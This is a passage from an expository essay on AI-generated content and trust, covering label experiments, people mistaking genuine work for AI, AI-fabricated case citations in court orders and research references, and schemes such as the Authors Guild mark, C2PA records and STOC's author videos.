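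Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested belief in the claims that accompany images. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. The posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. One group saw no labels and another saw correct ones. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, either lacking a label they should have had or carrying one they should not.

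Labels helped slightly in the case lawmakers want them to address, false claims illustrated with AI images. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent of the time without one. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. On balance, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 on a standard measure where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.47 in the group without labels. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, these scores correspond to about 58 and 59 percent correct.

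Participants seem to have taken the label "AI-generated" to mean that the claim was false. Better compliance with labeling would not correct this mistake. The group that saw perfect labels was no better at rejecting false claims shown with real photographs than the group that saw faulty labels, because a real photograph does not qualify for an AI label even when its caption is false.

Other studies disagree about whether labelling some items changes how people see unlabelled ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images, because labels on earlier images had two opposing effects that cancelled out: they made later images seem more human, but also made people more sceptical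 in general. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines that found no such effect.

The evidence so far suggests a small effect that depends on the setting. All of these experiments used news posts, headlines or political images. An editor or judge who reads hundreds of documents under a disclosure rule might infer more from the absence of a disclosure than the participants did, or might learn to infer nothing from it.

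### Genuine work that people take for AI

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss human work. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI copy. When asked afterwards, 47.2 percent of those who saw the real photograph said AI had generated it, compared with 45.8 percent of those who saw the AI copy without a label. Crediting the photographer lowered the first figure only to 42.9 percent.

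Adena and colleagues found that participants who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was genuine. The suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it. The question also allowed only yes or no, so some of the 47 percent were probably guessing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found similar suspicion among people who had seen only correct labels, 67 percent of whom said they had noticed unlabeled AI images when there were none.

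*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who see art without labels tend to credit the pictures they like to humans, whatever their source. A human artist's work is therefore more likely to be mistaken for AI if people dislike it. People may also trust AI work less only when they are unsure where work comes from. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which readers trusted AI-written text less only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI work.

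Labels do not necessarily make people more distrustful in general. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found, with a high-quality sample of British adults, that a label made an article seem less accurate but did not make readers more concerned about misinformation in general. Direct reminders that AI-generated content is hard to detect have a stronger effect. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers' trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5 percent, and after five months subscriber retention was 1.1 percent higher, which cut the cancellation rate by about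 a third.

Campante and colleagues argue that a trustworthy source becomes more valuable as false material spreads. If so, institutions that check their work could benefit from general distrust. But readers can seldom tell whether an institution has checked its work, so a careless one may benefit from the same reputation until someone finds an error.

### False authorities in court decisions

Courts depend on a reputation for reliability, because lawyers rely on judges' orders. But in many American state courts, a lawyer for one of the parties drafts the order and the judge signs it. A citation to a fabricated case in the lawyer's draft can then end up in an official decision.

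In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals, described one such order. A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that she had not been properly notified of it. The court refused, relying on two cases that did not exist. A lawyer had apparently drafted the order, according to the Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. The woman pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal, and the appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and penalised her former husband's lawyer.

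In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court corrected a similar error in a murder case. A trial judge had denied Hannah Payne a new trial with the help of a prosecutor's brief that cited nonexistent cases, and the Supreme Court vacated the denial and sent the case back (Bloomberg Government, *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs*, 2026). A month later the Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with another order that a party's lawyer had drafted, this time in a dispute involving a school district (Berman, *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, 2026).

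These errors came to light because someone appealed. Berman also refers to a case in which a litigant forfeited the right to complain that a court had relied on fictional cases. Someone who cannot afford an appeal, or who assumes that the judge has read the cited cases, may never learn that they were fictional.

Federal judges' staff have made the same mistake. Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in June 2025 that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. He and Wingate later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff had used AI and that the drafts had skipped the usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Both judges withdrew their rulings. Wingate at first said only that his order had contained "clerical errors", but after the Senate inquiry he called its release "a lapse in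 human oversight" (Fox News, *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors*).

ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that, according to the judges, notices in the public case files recorded the removals. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wanted the faulty originals put back in the files so that the public could see what had happened (the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*). Removing a faulty order keeps other people from relying on it, but also makes it harder to learn how the error arose. A court can prevent reliance and preserve the evidence by keeping the original in the file and clearly marking every page as withdrawn by the judge.

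Grassley also argued that it did not matter whether an intern or a clerk had caused the errors, because judges issue orders in their own names. Judges apply the same rule to lawyers. It identifies who must correct a mistake, but the people in the case still depend on someone having read the order before it took effect.

### Invented references in research

An invented reference can spread from paper to paper because authors sometimes copy references without opening the cited work. Search engines can make this easier. Google Scholar, for instance, lists works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. If a published paper cites an article that doesn't exist, the article may get its own entry, and a later author who searches for the title will find that entry.

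This also weakens the look-up test that courts and conferences rely on. A mention of an article no longer shows that it exists, so a checker has to find the article itself. Similarly, a search for a fictitious case may turn up the judge's order that cited it.

Corrections work best before publication. In 2026, ACL's check prevented the publication of more than 100 accepted papers with nonexistent references. *PLOS ONE* discovered untraceable references in one paper only after publishing it, and later retracted the paper. A retraction doesn't correct later papers that have already copied a reference. Each journal would have to find the copied reference and publish its own correction.

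### Certifying the human side

If labels on AI work leave unlabeled work in doubt, institutions could certify human work instead. Research on fact-checking gives this some support. As Pawelczyk and colleagues note, the extra trust in unmarked headlines disappeared when the experimenters also marked some headlines as verified. Readers then had no reason to treat an unmarked headline as approved. The schemes in the table certify very different things.

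| Scheme | What somebody verifies | How a person could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| "Human Authored" mark on a book | That the author declared the text human-written | Make a false declaration |
| Signed record of a file's origin | Which device or program signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Photograph a screen that shows an AI image |
| Author's video at STOC 2027 | That an author can explain the paper, if a reviewer watches | Rehearse an AI-written script |

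The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Authors declare that a human wrote the book's text, apart from minor uses of AI such as grammar checking, and sign a licence to use the Guild's trademarked logo. The Guild can act against someone who misuses the logo, but it would first have to prove AI use, usually from the finished text alone. Dishonest authors also have more reason to misuse the mark as readers come to value it more. The mark certifies only human authorship, so a book that carries it may still contain many factual errors.

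Signed origin records rely on cryptography rather than the author's word. Under the C2PA standard, which several large platforms have adopted, a camera or program attaches to a file a signed record of the tool used and any later edits, so that others can detect tampering. YouTube uses these records to tell viewers that a video was "captured with a camera". But Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that screenshots and platforms that don't support the standard remove the record. A missing record therefore proves nothing, and honest photographers lose their evidence when others copy their pictures. Even a valid record doesn't verify the caption. Such records would be even weaker evidence for text, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer into a program that records every keystroke.

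### STOC's test of understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors and reviewers to use AI for its 2027 edition but decided to test whether authors understand their papers. The program committee's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee feared a flood of submissions and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own work.

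Authors must therefore submit publicly and under their own names, and each may submit no more than five papers. For every paper, at least one author must appear in a 20- to 30-minute video and explain the problem, the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a human author must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

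STOC's *Call for Papers* also still requires authors to disclose substantive AI use, but exempts light copy-editing. In its explanation, the committee goes further, asking everyone to disclose fully and suggesting a paragraph on AI use even in papers that involved none.

It is hard to talk convincingly to experts for half an hour about mathematics one doesn't understand. To cheat on the video, an author would have to study an AI-written proof long enough to acquire some of the understanding that the committee wants, whereas a false declaration of human authorship takes only a signature. But even a good video does not show who found the proof or whether it is correct. The speaker can record several attempts and never faces a question, and co-authors who never appear may understand nothing.

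Live questions would be a stronger test than the videos. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 it had thought reasonable to expect. Fifteen minutes of questions per paper would take about 416 hours, or a little over four hours for each of the 99 committee members. Limiting the questions to papers close to acceptance would take much less time. The conference will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to say how much the videos have influenced them.

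Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, argued that conferences should change their policies because good papers produced almost entirely by AI are becoming more common. If a conference sorted papers by how much AI had contributed, readers would know more about how each paper was produced. But authors who wanted credit for human work could understate AI's share, and the committee would have little way to prove it.

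### Whether origin matters if someone has checked

Some people think readers should care only about whether somebody checked a work. An error does the same harm whoever made it, and labeling a work's origin can make people reject true claims, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. The ACM, a computing society, has moved in this direction. Its updated authorship policy, as quoted in *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, sets expectations for responsible use instead of requiring authors "to disclose all uses of large language models". How well this approach works depends on whether anyone other than the author can check the work.

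The checking view works badly for witness statements. If a witness remembers a van that might have been blue, and AI changes this to "a blue van", the witness may approve the sentence without noticing that the doubt has gone. Nobody else can compare it with the original, which exists only in the witness's memory, and the new wording may change that memory. This is a good reason for the declaration that the Civil Justice Council proposed for trial witnesses' statements. Its defenders can reply that lawyers have long drafted statements for witnesses to sign, and that cross-examination exposes some distortions, but that is also an argument for limiting how much lawyers reword.

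A conference can check part of a peer reviewer's work. An area chair can see whether a review describes the paper correctly, and ICML's trial found no measurable loss of quality when reviewers were allowed limited AI use. However, a conference asks several reviewers because it wants separate opinions. If three reviewers each judge a paper correctly 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If all three paste in the verdict of one model that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. Human reviewers share some errors too, so the real difference would be smaller. The area chair could not detect this loss of accuracy by reading the reviews one by one and would need to know how the reviewers had worked.

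The view is strongest for a proof checked by a program such as Lean, which tests every step of a formally written proof against a fixed set of logical rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it. Someone still has to read the theorem and its definitions, though not the individual steps, because a valid proof can prove something other than what its author claims. If a definition accidentally describes an object that can't exist, every statement about all such objects can be proved. Experts can check the theorem and definitions without knowing who wrote the proof, usually in far less time than it takes to read the whole argument. At STOC, the authors would still have to make the video, because the committee also wants speakers who can explain why they studied the problem and what researchers might try next.
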